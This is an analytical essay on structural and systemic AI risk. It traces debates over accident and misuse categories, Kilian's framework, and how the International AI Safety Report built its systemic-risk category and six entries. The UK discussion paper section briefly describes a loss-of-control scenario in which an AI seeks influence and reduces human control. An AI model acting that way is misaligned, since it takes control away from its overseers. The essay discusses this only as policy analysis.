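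A risk can be structural even when everyone involved is at fault, though the exchange shows how easily people confuse structure with blame. By the 2019 article's single-agent test, the ten developers who all skip extra testing create a structural risk, yet one could reasonably call every one of them negligent. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) later used the term as it had sounded to Shah, applying "structural risks" to harms from the interaction of several agents in which "no single agent is at fault". Read strictly, that definition would exclude the case of the ten developers.

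Other commenters defended the old division for practical reasons. Steven Byrnes wanted a simple way to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against its makers' wishes from one that does so because they wanted it to. He said newcomers keep assuming he means the second, even after he has told them many times that he means the first. Rob Bensinger thought the only question was whether the developers intended the result. On this view, if someone tries to become a dictator with an AI and loses control of it, the result counts as an accident, because what he wanted made no difference to the outcome.

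But Byrnes also supplied one of the best cases against a two-way division. He imagined two countries that each give a powerful AI the task of winning a war. Both systems do as their generals ask, and between them they wipe out humanity. Neither side has misused its system as Byrnes defines misuse, and neither system has malfunctioned. He concluded that accident and misuse are poor categories for sorting existential risk, though he still thought such wars were an edge case. He and Krueger therefore agreed that the two categories leave a gap but disagreed about how much of the danger lies in it, which a change of terminology would not settle.

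### Kilian's framework

Kyle Kilian of the Transformative Futures Institute and Florida Atlantic University has made the fullest attempt to turn the idea into a research programme. His *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) defines structural risks as the dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within society, including "reciprocal chains of events, incentive structures, and power asymmetries". These dynamics are not harms in themselves, and every widely used technology has similar ones. Kilian himself says that all general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the personal computer, have cascading indirect effects. The definition therefore helps researchers decide where to look for risks but gives them no way to decide that a risk is not structural.

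Kilian divides structural risks into three classes according to where they start, building on Clarke and Whittlestone's two groups. In *antecedent structural causes*, the risk starts with social conditions. For example, software developers have a strong habit of publishing their work openly, and a state that quickly builds a published model into its defences then depends on the safety standards of whoever made it. In *antecedent AI system causes*, the risk starts with the technology, as when recommendation algorithms gradually push users towards more extreme content. Here he relies on what is "widely believed" about social media and elections, which is weaker support than a measured effect.

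The third class, *deleterious feedback loops*, is his addition. China's policy of removing barriers between civilian and military research deepened American distrust. He writes that US restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China then created a black market and sped up China's efforts to make its own. Each step gave the other side a reason for the next. The 2019 article had described influence in both directions but had paid less attention to how the two might reinforce each other. Researchers can also test whether such a loop exists. If the restrictions did speed up Chinese chip-making, investment and output should have risen faster after them than they would have otherwise.

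Pilditch, a colleague at the same institute, described one loop at length in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024). It begins when organisations ask language models for help with difficult forecasts and plans, where bad answers are hard to recognise. Users who see no errors trust the model more, check it less and lose practice at reasoning for themselves, and other organisations take the growing use as a sign that the tool works. Pilditch saw little evidence in 2024 that the models were competent at these tasks, though newer models may well be better. The loop depends less on how good the models are than on whether users know how good they are, and he says that an accurate picture of current performance would do much to remedy the problem.

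His case begins as innocent misuse, and he calls the result a structural risk. He also describes structural risks both as a "class" and as a perspective that policy needs to adopt. Kilian does the same and partly admits the difficulty. He calls sorting his classes "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", since each interaction sets off others, and says structural risks can be framed more clearly as a perspective. In his section on policy, he says accidents, misuse and structural risks can all go "under the same umbrella". He also cites Clarke and Krueger as holding that most AI risks are inherently structural. Krueger does say something close to that, but Clarke writes that any risk can be looked at structurally, which doesn't support a claim about how many risks are structural.

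To measure structural risk, Kilian proposes an index like those that companies use for political risk. It has four dimensions with two variables each:

- the spread of AI (how fast it advances and how widely it propagates);
- its integration (commercial and military);
- AI policy (improvement and deterioration);
- dependence on AI (by individuals and by organisations).

Researchers would score each variable on a common scale, perhaps 1 to 10, using data from bodies such as the OECD and expert judgement for things like press reports. They would then calculate a total for a country, an organisation or the world. Kilian says the index would quantify only the forces behind a specific risk, not the risk itself. He does not calculate it for any country.

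Even as a measure of forces, the index is incomplete. He names trust, power and incentives as the three drivers of structural risk, but none of the eight variables measures any of them directly, although he does say that data on trust between allies would be a vital addition. A country whose hospitals quickly adopted well-tested software would score high on spread, integration and dependence, even if nobody there had any reason to cut corners. A country that adopted AI slowly could get a safer score, even if two of its firms were locked in a reckless race. The index would be a reasonable measure of how exposed a society is to AI, which is worth knowing but is different from the forces that drive structural risk.

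Kilian's second proposal, agent-based simulation, is closer to the original idea. A researcher gives simulated people, companies, malicious actors and states rules for how to behave, then runs the model hundreds or thousands of times to see what their interactions produce. Changing one developer's rule, then every developer's, and comparing the results would directly test whether a risk persists when one actor behaves better. The outcome would depend heavily on the rules, just as the result for the ten developers depended on an invented 5%, and Kilian neither specifies a set of rules nor reports a run. His loops make the idea easier to apply to a particular sequence of events, and simulation is a sensible way to test it, but his version of the category is only broader than the one it replaces.

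### Where a boundary could go

Structure can't be a separate category of risk if it is a perspective that applies to every risk. Treating it as a class of risks requires a boundary, and writers after 2019 drew at least three. Suppose a company releases a barely tested medical system because a rival is about to launch, and the system then gives patients wrong doses.

If the third category covers risks that are neither accidents nor misuse, as in Askell and colleagues' paper, it excludes this case because the system malfunctioned. It also excludes the case if it requires that no single agent be at fault, because the company plainly was. If the category covers risks in which incentives matter most, it includes the case only if someone can show that the company would have tested for longer without the rival. Few published studies contain the evidence about the company's decision needed to show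 this, so a review that relies on existing research can hardly supply it.

Someone who treats structure as a perspective would not have to assign the case to one category of risk. They would ask about the rival wherever the wrong doses came up, including in a chapter on malfunctions. So the International AI Safety Report's chapter on systemic risks is not enough to show whether the writers used the structural idea.

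## Where the report's systemic category came from, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023, four months before governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, *Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023) named a third category of AI risk "systemic risks". That autumn the British government drew up a different three-part list of AI risks for the Bletchley summit. The Interim Report of May 2024 resembles both. The three documents differ mainly in where they put the reasoning about incentives that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had called structural.

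### A map for European lawmakers

Pegah Maham and Sabrina Küspert wrote for Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank on technology and society, while the EU's institutions were still negotiating the AI Act. They wanted policymakers to see the whole range of risks from general-purpose AI, and they described nine, three in each of three categories. Risks from unreliability are discrimination, false information and privacy violations, and accidents. Misuse risks are cybercrime, biological weapons, and politically motivated abuse such as disinformation. Systemic risks are the centralisation of economic power, the spread of a few developers' values, and disruption that happens faster than society can adapt.

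Maham and Küspert trace the systemic risks to two sources. The first is the concentration of development in a few companies. Few companies have the computing power, data and talent to train an advanced model, so thousands of other businesses build their products on a handful of models. Those businesses depend on the developers' terms for access and on cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The second source is the speed of adoption. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, and one market survey counted over 800 applications built on general-purpose models by July 2023, up from 300 in January. These figures measure adoption, and the harm is inferred from them.

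Judged by the four questions taken from the 2019 article, the economic part of this category fits the idea of structural risk well. Maham and Küspert say that systemic risks would remain even if a model were entirely reliable. They also say that if models can replace workers at many skill levels, income moves from employees to the owners of the models. Poorer countries could lose most, because they have less capital and rely more on labour-intensive industries. The remedies they mention, such as redistribution and international agreements, are beyond the power of any one company. They add that experts disagree about how many jobs are at stake.

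The case about values is weaker. Developers now adjust models after their main training using guidelines they write themselves, so a few companies could influence the opinions of a very large number of users. As evidence, Maham put one pair of questions to ChatGPT. When she asked why rent caps are bad, it gave only arguments against them, but when she asked why they are good, it gave arguments on both sides. Maham and Küspert also cite a study in which ChatGPT's answers to a German voting quiz came closest to the Green party's positions, with the same result over repeated trials. Both findings concern what the model writes, and neither shows that users' views are converging. Letting each user adjust a chatbot to his or her own politics is the obvious remedy, but it might produce echo chambers.

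Maham and Küspert come closest to the 2019 article outside their systemic category, in their section on accidents. They write that competition can lead companies or nations to deploy models that are not fully reliable, and to supervise those models less, if the models do better in most cases. Here structure influences AI, much as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of the Uber crash. Maham and Küspert put this risk under unreliability because the resulting harm would be an accident.

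Maham and Küspert also put privacy there, since their main concern is a model that memorises personal data and repeats it. The privacy concern in the 2019 article was instead the growing incentive to collect and sell such data. Maham and Küspert warn that their categories overlap, so they would probably not object if a reader moved either risk.

### The discussion paper for Bletchley

In its introduction to the summit, the British government named misuse and loss of control as the main subjects. It pointed to work on other harms at the OECD, the Council of Europe and elsewhere, and added that it did not mean to minimise the wider societal risks.

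The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper to support the summit, groups risks under three headings: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Its examples of societal harms are damage to the information environment, disruption of the labour market, and bias. The government presented these as a selection, and said that the paper did not represent its policy or the views of the eight experts who had commented on it.

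Before the three headings comes a separate list of "cross-cutting risk factors", which the UK government describes as technical and societal conditions that could aggravate a number of risks. There are six:

1. Developers find it hard to design safe models for open-ended uses.
2. Nobody has a reliable way to evaluate their safety.
3. It may be difficult to track how people deploy and use them.
4. The industry lacks established safety standards.
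5. Developers may have too little incentive to reduce risk.
6. A few companies may come to dominate the market.

The fifth factor contains the fullest structural argument in the paper. The government treats the harm from unsafe AI as an externality, like the damage from carbon emissions, and adds that competition makes the problem worse. In a "race to the bottom", developers hurry and spend too little on safety, and a developer that alone committed to strict standards might lose ground to the others. This account satisfies the second, third and fourth questions because the risk persists even if one developer behaves better, the incentive is explicit, and the problem calls for collective action.

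The sixth factor also has a mechanism. High initial costs keep small firms out, and a leading firm can extend its advantage by collecting user data or using its own AI to speed up its research. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had mentioned this possibility only in a clause.

The government also applies structural reasoning to loss of control, which it says could happen in two ways. An AI system could actively seek influence and reduce human control, or people could gradually hand over decisions because AI systems are cheaper or more effective, with competition adding to the pressure. Taking back control would then become increasingly difficult. AI could end up steering society against its long-term interests without any developer intending it, and the government again compares the difficulty of stopping such a process to climate change. It also reports that many experts think loss of control is very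 unlikely.

The section on societal harms has much less of this. On jobs, it lists the most exposed sectors (IT, finance and law) and says that new roles may roughly offset the lost ones, as they did before 1980, but it does not explain why a particular employer would replace staff. One good exception is that AI-generated answers in search engines may reduce visits to news sites, and the lost income would weaken organisations that expose false information, which harms the public even if nobody lies.

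### The Interim Report's arrangement

Six months after Bletchley, Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, presented the Interim Report, to which 75 experts had contributed. The writers already used the three categories of the later editions, and listed six systemic risks in this order:

1. labour market risks;
2. the global AI divide;
3. market concentration and single points of failure;
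4. risks to the environment;
5. risks to privacy;
6. copyright infringement.

These six take up about nine pages, three of them on the labour market. The next section covers cross-cutting risk factors, first technical and then societal, with about two pages on the societal ones. These include competitive incentives to release products quickly, perhaps at the expense of careful risk management, and the danger that regulation will fall behind the technology.

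| Subject | Maham and Küspert | UK government discussion paper | Interim Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Systemic | Societal harm | Systemic |
| Gap between countries | Systemic | No heading | Systemic |
| Market concentration | Systemic | Cross-cutting factor | Systemic |
| Environment | No heading | No heading | Systemic |
| Privacy | Unreliability | No heading | Systemic |
| Copyright | Brief mention under jobs | No heading | Systemic |
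| Bias | Unreliability | Societal harm | Malfunction |
| Loss of control | Unreliability (accidents) | Separate category | Malfunction |
| Competition between developers | Unreliability (accidents) | Cross-cutting factor | Cross-cutting factor |

The report's three main categories are closer to Maham and Küspert's than to the government's. The report and Maham and Küspert both use the name "systemic risks" and class bias and loss of control as failures. The cross-cutting factors match those in the discussion paper, including the division into technical and societal. The writers most likely combined a three-part division already in circulation with a list they knew from the summit that had commissioned their work. This is an inference from the layout of the documents, and the writers could have arrived at a three-part division without Maham and Küspert.

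Moving bias to malfunctions is understandable, because the government had already remarked that bias can be seen as a kind of alignment problem, in which the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Loss of control fits that category less well. A system that escapes its operators has malfunctioned, but people could also gradually hand over decisions to systems that do exactly what their buyers want. Judged by its cause, that scenario seems to belong with the systemic risks.

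The British government treated market concentration as a condition that might make other risks worse. The Interim Report later treated it as a risk in its own right, paired with single points of failure. The two treatments are compatible, since dependence on a few companies can be harmful in itself and can also raise the risk of other harms. But treating concentration as a harm leads to questions about customers and what happens if a widely used model fails, while treating it as a cause leads to questions about the developers' conduct.

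All three social and economic harms from the 2019 article are among the six. This is only weak evidence that the article influenced the report, because many people who had never read it worried about the same things. The Interim Report has no heading for the article's fullest examples, nuclear deterrence and the cybersecurity dilemma. Scope may explain part of the omission, since the report covers general-purpose AI, and a program that searches sensor data for submarines could well be narrow AI.

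The report also left competition between developers out of the systemic category. It therefore separated the two directions of influence in the 2019 article, putting AI's effects on society mostly under systemic risks and competition's effects on the people who build AI under cross-cutting factors.

There is a good argument for this arrangement, since pressure to release early can both make a malfunction more likely and leave a model with weak safeguards against criminals. A factor that applies to every category is closer to Clarke and Whittlestone's "perspective" than another entry on a list of harms would be. But the arrangement makes the connections between the two sections hard to see. Large firms may race because they expect the market to reward only a few winners, and their race may then leave the market with only a few firms. The Interim Report covers the first half of that loop in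 one section and the second half in another.

### A definition from a call for grants

The 2025 report kept the six subjects. It took its definition of the category, in section 2.3, from a 2024 call for grants by the UK's AI Safety Institute, which hosted the report's secretariat. The Institute offered money for research on "systemic safety", meaning ways to protect the society and infrastructure in which companies and governments were deploying AI.

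The wording suits that purpose. Much of the Institute's other work consisted of testing individual models for dangerous capabilities, so it needed to tell applicants that this funding was for something different. The phrase "beyond the capabilities of individual models" makes that clear in a few words. The broad definition also helps by inviting proposals from economists, engineers and lawyers.

The grant call's definition of the category has less content than Maham and Küspert's. They had named two causes, the concentration of development and the speed of adoption, so a reader could ask whether a given harm came from either. The grant call's definition names no cause apart from deployment. It covers only how wide the harm is and the fact that a test of the model would not reveal it. A writer can meet that standard without mentioning anyone's incentives, though the definition still allows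 structural reasoning, such as an explanation of why firms replace workers.

The definition also cannot explain why the report does not class competition between developers as a systemic risk. A race that leads several companies to release unsafe products is a broad social problem, and no test of a single model would detect it. The better explanation is that the writers had already placed competition among the cross-cutting factors in 2024. The term is also older than the call, because Maham and Küspert were using it in 2023.

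### Footnotes and shared people

Citations are the most direct evidence of where these ideas came from, and at the most important points they are to sources other than the 2019 article. When Maham and Küspert introduce their systemic category, they cite Stanford publications on foundation models and on the state of AI, an article Küspert co-wrote on how companies build on such models, and two OpenAI customer stories. The 2025 report cites the grants call for its definition.

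The UK government's discussion paper has a closer connection to the structural perspective. Its notes on competition cite a 2022 handbook chapter by Dafoe on the governance of AI, the 2019 paper by Askell and colleagues on cooperation, and an earlier model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. They do not cite the article in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed the structural perspective. Dafoe was therefore a source for the government's argument about incentives, which appears in the list of factors and not under societal harms. If the structural idea reached the Interim Report this way, it would have arrived in the section on cross-cutting factors, where the report discusses competition.

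A missing citation is weak evidence that a text arrived at the idea of structural risk independently, because by 2022 the idea was familiar enough for writers to pick it up from one another without citing a source. A citation would also be weak evidence of influence if it only supported a passing remark. The references are more useful for showing which part of an argument a source supported, as they do for Dafoe's chapter.

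Overlaps between the people involved are even harder to interpret. In 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe thanked seven colleagues for contributing to their ideas, including Ben Garfinkel, who later belonged to the writing group of the 2025 report. He probably knew the structural argument well, but he is not among the contributors to the Interim Report, which already had the systemic category and its six entries. As a member of the writing group, he could have affected the wording of the 2025 edition or argued for changes that his colleagues rejected, but he could not have introduced the category. Showing influence would require more specific evidence, such as a draft, a comment or a passage that closely follows the 2019 article.

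The Interim Report has one earlier link to Dafoe. Its secretariat thanked five British organisations for their support and comments, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, which he had directed in 2019. The secretariat did not specify what the Centre commented on.

Four of the eight experts who commented on the Bletchley paper also worked on the Interim Report: Bengio as chair, and Arvind Narayanan, Paul Christiano and John McDermid as senior advisers. They had seen the government's list of cross-cutting factors, which makes it more plausible that the Interim Report's list comes from there, though the similarity of the two lists is stronger evidence.

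Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was the first author of the report on foundation models that Maham and Küspert cite at the start of their systemic chapter, and he was in the Interim Report's writing group. One could trace the category to him about as convincingly as to Garfinkel, but one person's involvement in both documents proves little in either case.

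## The six systemic risks in the 2025 report

The six systemic risk entries took up about nine pages in the Interim Report and fill more than thirty in the 2025 report, which leaves room for explanation as well as figures. They follow largely the same plan, covering definitions, the main argument, new findings since the Interim Report, gaps in the evidence and difficulties for policymakers. The plan has no section for incentives, so these appear only where the writers chose to discuss them. The four questions drawn from the 2019 article help to find those passages.

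Some of the figures are now old. Bengio and colleagues left the environment, privacy and copyright out of the 2026 report, so later evidence on these subjects has to come from other sources. Much of it is in the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which also covers the divide between countries and market concentration.

### Labour markets

The 2025 report makes no single forecast for jobs. It says the effect will depend on how quickly AI improves, how widely businesses adopt it, and how demand for human labour responds when AI makes workers more productive.

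Demand is the least obvious of these. Suppose AI cuts the time a writer needs for an article from four hours to two. If clients used to order 100 articles a month and now order 150 because articles are cheaper, paid work falls from 400 hours to 300. If they order 250, it rises to 500. The same tool can shrink one occupation and expand another, depending on how much more customers buy when the price falls.

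One study cited in the entry estimates that current AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, where fewer jobs consist of mental tasks. The 60% figure covers gains as well as losses, so it is a poor guide to how many jobs will disappear. Customer service agents with an AI assistant became 14% more productive on average, and programmers finished a test task 55.8% faster. But freelance writers lost work after ChatGPT's release. In the marketplace study described earlier, their earnings fell by a larger percentage than the number of jobs on offer, perhaps because those who still found work did less of it or accepted lower pay. Among firms that used AI, 27% reported that it had replaced some of their workers' tasks, but only 5% reported any change in employment, and more than half of those changes were increases.

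The structural part of the entry is the economic pressure on firms to adopt AI quickly if it raises productivity. The pressure is stronger with AI agents, systems that carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision, because an agent can take over a whole workflow without a person checking each step. According to the report, competition is likely to speed up adoption, which would leave governments less time to help workers. The report also lists factors that could slow adoption, including unreliable systems, regulation, cost and customers who prefer human work. A study of computer vision found that only 23% of the tasks firms could automate were worth automating at the time, though falling prices would raise that share.

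Automation also changes who receives income. Labour's share of world income fell by about six percentage points between 1980 and 2022, and a tenth of earners typically receive most of the income from capital. If AI replaces workers on a large scale, the owners of capital would gain further. Firms in rich countries might also automate work they now send abroad, which would close off one way poorer countries have developed. Within an occupation, however, AI may narrow income gaps, since the least experienced workers often gain most from its assistance.

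Losing a job can harm people for a long time. Studies of earlier layoffs found that workers who had found new jobs still earned 5% to 30% less, for as long as 20 years. The International AI Safety Report finds little evidence on which policies protect workers, including whether retraining works, and has little data on AI adoption outside the United States or on long-term effects.

This account is structural by the four questions. The harm can occur without misuse or malfunction, and one employer that kept its staff would not stop its competitors from automating. AI affects structure here by changing what an employer gains from replacing a worker. Governments usually have to provide the support for displaced workers, although one government can do a lot within its own borders.

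### The divide between countries

The second risk is the "AI R&D divide", the gap between regions in AI research and development. In 2023, the United States produced 56% of the general-purpose models that researchers counted as notable.

Cost is the main reason. Nvidia's H100, one of the most powerful AI chips at the time, cost $20,000 to $30,000, and developers typically train a leading model on thousands or tens of thousands of such chips. Ten thousand of them would cost $200 million to $300 million, excluding data centres and electricity. The cost of training the most advanced models had grown by a factor of two to three each year for eight years, and a single model could cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

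Researchers in poorer countries therefore often adapt models that foreign companies have published. These models tend to be less accurate in languages that were rare in their training data, and they typically come with copyright and privacy restrictions. The researchers also depend on partners in richer countries for computing power and access to leading conferences. Many of the most skilled move to countries that already have an AI industry, which makes it harder to build one at home. This process reinforces itself, though the report describes it briefly and does not estimate its strength.

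Poorer countries do take part in AI development through what the entry calls "ghost work", the mostly hidden labour of collecting, cleaning and labelling data. The work brings income but often few protections, and some workers have to look at graphic material that can cause post-traumatic stress. The platforms that hire them move between countries in search of cheaper labour. A country that insisted on better conditions might therefore lose the work to another. This is the problem of the single agent from the 2019 article, although the entry does not make that connection.

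Microsoft had announced a $1 billion initiative in Kenya that included a data centre campus. According to the International AI Safety Report, projects of this sort will improve access to computing power but are unlikely to do much about the global divide in AI research and development. The report identifies solutions as the main gap in the evidence. There is no evidence that training programmes lead to significant new models, and new computing infrastructure might go unused if a country had too few specialists. Measures of the divide are also biased, because they often count papers in leading journals and conferences that publish only in English.

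Later figures show much the same pattern. In 2025 the United States produced 59 notable models, China 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United States therefore had 55% of the total, close to its share two years earlier, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of model. *Research and Development*, a chapter summary from the annual AI Index of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the same figures for the United States and China. The United Nations University gives 50 and 30, so the count seems to have changed between versions. Computing power is more concentrated than model production. The United States had 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest known clusters, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%.

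China's position weakens the argument that cost decides everything. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China (The Next Web, 2026). Yet in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The investment figures leave out state funding, so the real gap in resources may be smaller. Countries that lack both private and state funding are in a different position from China.

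The movement of talent has changed more. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, though Switzerland and Singapore have the most per person. The fall in arrivals does not necessarily mean that more researchers and developers are staying in poorer countries.

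Access to AI is spreading faster than the ability to build it. According to the UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence*, AI has reached 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. But two in three people use it in some rich countries, compared with only about one in twenty in many of the poorest. The UN panel argues that use should not be the only measure, since a country that relies on foreign models and cloud services may gain access while losing control over their standards, safeguards and local fit. UN Geneva (2025) reported that 118 countries were absent from global discussions of AI governance.

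The panel also mentions the coercive power of being able to withdraw computing support, which creates an incentive that the 2025 entry doesn't mention. A state whose companies run other countries' AI can pressure them, and a dependent state has a reason to pay for its own infrastructure even if the foreign service is cheaper. The panel adds that building advanced AI may now take coalitions of countries that pool their money, data and energy, which answers the fourth question for most of the world.

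### Market concentration and single points of failure

The costs that keep out most countries also keep out most companies, and the third entry explains why this may get worse without anyone planning it. A company pays most of the cost of an AI model before it has any customers, and each query then costs little. If a model costs $200 million, that is $200 per user for a company with a million users and $2 per user for a company with a hundred million. The larger company can charge less or spend more on its next model. It also collects more user data, which it can use to improve the model and attract more users.

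Control over hardware strengthens the same firms. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together controlled 67% of cloud computing, so a smaller developer often has to rent computing power from a company that sells competing AI. If governments help small firms grow, large firms may then buy them.

This mechanism, increasing returns to scale, is the clearest in the chapter and one of the three that the 2019 article mentions. The entry supports it with cost estimates and market shares, which show that the market is concentrated but not how much each part of the loop contributes. The report's discussion of open-weight models, which anyone can download, suggests that they could slow the loop by reducing other firms' reliance on a few suppliers, though the report describes their overall effect on competition as uncertain.

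The second half of the entry describes how, when much of society depends on the same few models, a bug or security flaw in one of them could disrupt banks, hospitals and government agencies at the same time. Suppose ten banks use ten different systems, each with a 1% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten banks are hit in the same year is about one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten use the same system, it is one in a hundred. Each bank faces a 1% risk in both cases, so none has a reason of its own to avoid the popular system. Much of the cost of failing together would fall on customers and other businesses, which makes it an externality.

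The International AI Safety Report explains why the market has few suppliers, but it does not examine this choice by the banks. It treats the danger as a technical one, to be reduced by standards, audits and reporting. According to the report, the main gap in the evidence is the lack of any established way to model how a failure would spread between sectors.

The four questions have different answers for the two halves. A concentrated market can do harm without any malfunction, for instance when the leading firms charge high prices, and it would persist if one firm behaved generously. A simultaneous failure begins with a malfunction or an attack, and a supplier that fixed the flaw in time would prevent that failure. The structural part is the shared dependence, which makes the flaw much more harmful and which no single customer can end by leaving.

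By 2026 the best evidence of dependence concerned hardware. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, one company has at least 80% of the world market at three steps in the supply chain: ASML in machines for printing the most advanced chips, TSMC in manufacturing and Nvidia in chip design. In high-bandwidth memory, cloud services and the sale of access to AI models, the three largest suppliers together have over 60%. UNU puts Nvidia's share of all installed AI computing capacity at over 60%, which is a different measure from its share of chip design. According to Stanford HAI, TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, although its expanded production in the United States began operating in 2025.

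A factory in Taiwan is a different single point of failure from the one described in the 2025 report. If it stopped, existing models would keep working but new capacity would run short, so the disruption would probably be slower than that from a flaw that reached every customer on the same day. The damage would also be harder to repair, because a software update can't replace a factory.

### The environment

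AI's energy use depends on how much computation people run and how much energy each computation takes. The 2025 report estimates that the computing power used for training grew about fourfold a year, while the energy needed per unit of computation fell by about 26% a year. If both trends held, the energy used for training would almost triple each year (4 × 0.74 = 2.96).

Everyday use of AI probably consumes more energy than training, though training attracts most of the attention. In 2022, Google and Meta attributed 60% to 70% of their AI energy use to running finished systems. Data centres and data transmission produced about 1% of the world's energy-related greenhouse gas emissions, and AI accounted for 10% to 28% of data centres' energy use. From these figures, the report estimates AI's share of energy-related emissions at 0.1% to 0.28%. The effects are much larger in some places, such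 as Ireland, where data centres used over 20% of the country's electricity in 2023.

Better technology may not solve the problem, because of what economists call the rebound effect. When something becomes more efficient it also becomes cheaper, and people use more of it. The report's definition says that the rebound cancels part of the expected saving, as when drivers of efficient cars drive further. Its main text claims that greater efficiency has tended to *increase* total energy use, which is a stronger claim and depends on demand. If AI needs half the energy per query and people make 50% more queries, total energy use falls by a quarter. If they make three times as many, it rises by half. The report suggests that this might happen with AI but gives no estimate of how demand for it responds to price.

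The other remedies also have drawbacks. Dry cooling saves water at power plants but makes them less efficient, and nuclear plants emit almost no carbon but use more water than gas plants. Companies also buy carbon offsets, but it is hard to verify that the reductions they pay for would not have happened anyway. Google's emissions rose by 13% in 2023, to 48% above their 2019 level, despite its investment in clean energy.

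The 2019 article did not list the environment among AI's effects on structure, although it named climate change as a harm that can arise without anyone intending it. Emissions are a standard externality because the warming affects everyone, while the benefits go to chatbot users and developers. A developer that cut its emissions would change the total only slightly, and could lose customers if the cuts made its service slower or more expensive. The entry describes the emissions and the rebound in detail but says little about why developers keep buying more computing power. The entry on market concentration gives part of the explanation, which is that larger models perform better and attract more users, but the report does not connect the two.

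Companies disclose little about how much of their energy goes to general-purpose AI, which the International AI Safety Report regards as a central gap. Forecasts of American data centres' electricity use in 2030 ranged from 270 to 930 terawatt-hours. Simple extrapolation has failed before. Between 2010 and 2020, internet traffic grew more than tenfold, but data centres' electricity use rose by only 6%.

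Statements from 2026 mostly confirm the direction. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) refers to a "concerning environmental toll", and the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* reports that the UN panel acknowledges data centres' large consumption of energy and water. Neither source shows how much of the load comes from general-purpose AI. UNU reports that global AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. If energy per computation had kept falling by 26% a year, the electricity needed to run all of that capacity would still have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. This is an upper limit, because not every chip runs all the time.

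### Privacy

The International AI Safety Report sorts privacy risks into three groups. Training risks arise because a model can memorise parts of its training data, and a user may be able to extract someone's personal details. Use risks arise when people give a system private information, such as medical records, and that information reaches others. Intentional harms include using AI to identify people from their writing style or photographs, or to infer their health or sexual preferences from text with their names removed.

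Most of the privacy risks fit the report's other categories. A chatbot that repeats a stranger's medical record has malfunctioned, and someone who uses AI to track down a person hiding from him is misusing it. The report seems to group these risks together because lawyers and regulators treat privacy as a single subject. That is a sensible reason for a chapter heading, but it has little to do with how the harm happens. A single developer could also help considerably by removing personal records from its data and keeping users' information on their own devices, which would protect its own users whatever its competitors did.

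A few parts of the entry are not simply cases of misuse or malfunction. Developers train models on personal information from the public web, often without people's knowledge, and the models work as intended. People can't fully protect themselves by being careful, since friends and relatives post pictures and facts about them. The entry also mentions that websites may one day need to tell humans from capable AI systems. If so, they might ask everyone to prove who they are, which would make surveillance easier. This is an effect of AI on structure, but the entry covers it in only one sentence.

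They largely leave out the mechanism that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind, that AI makes personal data easier to collect, distribute and sell. If data become more profitable, companies have more reason to gather them, and a company that refuses may end up with a worse product. Unlike a list of leaks, this mechanism explains why an industry of law-abiding firms might collect more data every year.

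As of the 2025 report, no major AI vendor had reported a high-profile leak of users' data, and researchers had found no explicit privacy violations that used general-purpose AI. The report gives this some weight because most jurisdictions require companies to disclose breaches of personal data. But some violations stay hidden for years, and data pass through so many hands that the source of a leak may be impossible to trace. The report also lists gaps in the evidence, including how much data models memorise and how likely they are to repeat it.

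The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes closer to the 2019 mechanism. It writes that AI development and deployment create incentives for companies and governments to collect, process, reuse and keep large amounts of data. It discusses this under the concentration of political power, so it worries more about a few organisations holding so much data than about records leaking. It does not measure how much more data AI has led anyone to collect. It is more hopeful about open-weight models, because an organisation that runs one on its own computers can keep its sensitive data there.

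### Copyright

Developers train general-purpose AI on vast amounts of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. Whether they need permission depends on the country. American courts apply fair use, which allows some unauthorised copying, while the EU, Japan, Israel and Singapore have their own copyright exceptions. American lawsuits over AI training were still undecided at the time of the 2025 report. Separately, a model may infringe copyright when it produces something close to a work in its training data, and common language models had memorised sections of the Harry Potter books.

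The entry on copyright contains some of the chapter's most detailed reasoning about incentives. The International AI Safety Report describes how several groups respond to legal uncertainty. Developers fear lawsuits, so they disclose less about their data. Independent researchers then find it harder to test models for bias or leaked personal information, because they don't know what went into them. Publishers fear that AI summaries will take their readers and revenue, so they block crawlers, the automated programs that copy web pages. The blocks also hinder search engines, archives and academic researchers. Large AI companies can pay for licences or build better crawlers, but smaller ones often cannot.

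The last step adds to the market concentration described earlier, which the report partly acknowledges when it mentions consequences for competition. No one in this chain has to act unreasonably. A newspaper that left its pages open while others closed theirs would give its work away without restoring the open web, and a developer that published its sources would expose itself to lawsuits that its competitors avoid. Even if training on copyrighted work turns out to be illegal, the chain does not depend on that misuse, because publishers began to put up barriers before the courts had decided and would still have a reason to protect their income if the developers won.

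The copyright entry lists missing tools where the other five have a paragraph on gaps in the evidence. Around 60% of popular datasets on the most widely used open platforms had missing or incorrect licence information, and developers had no reliable way to remove a work's influence from a trained model. Owners of small websites could not easily license their content to developers, because contracts were negotiated individually. These are problems of coordination as much as of engineering, since a shared licensing standard is useful only if both rights holders and developers adopt it.

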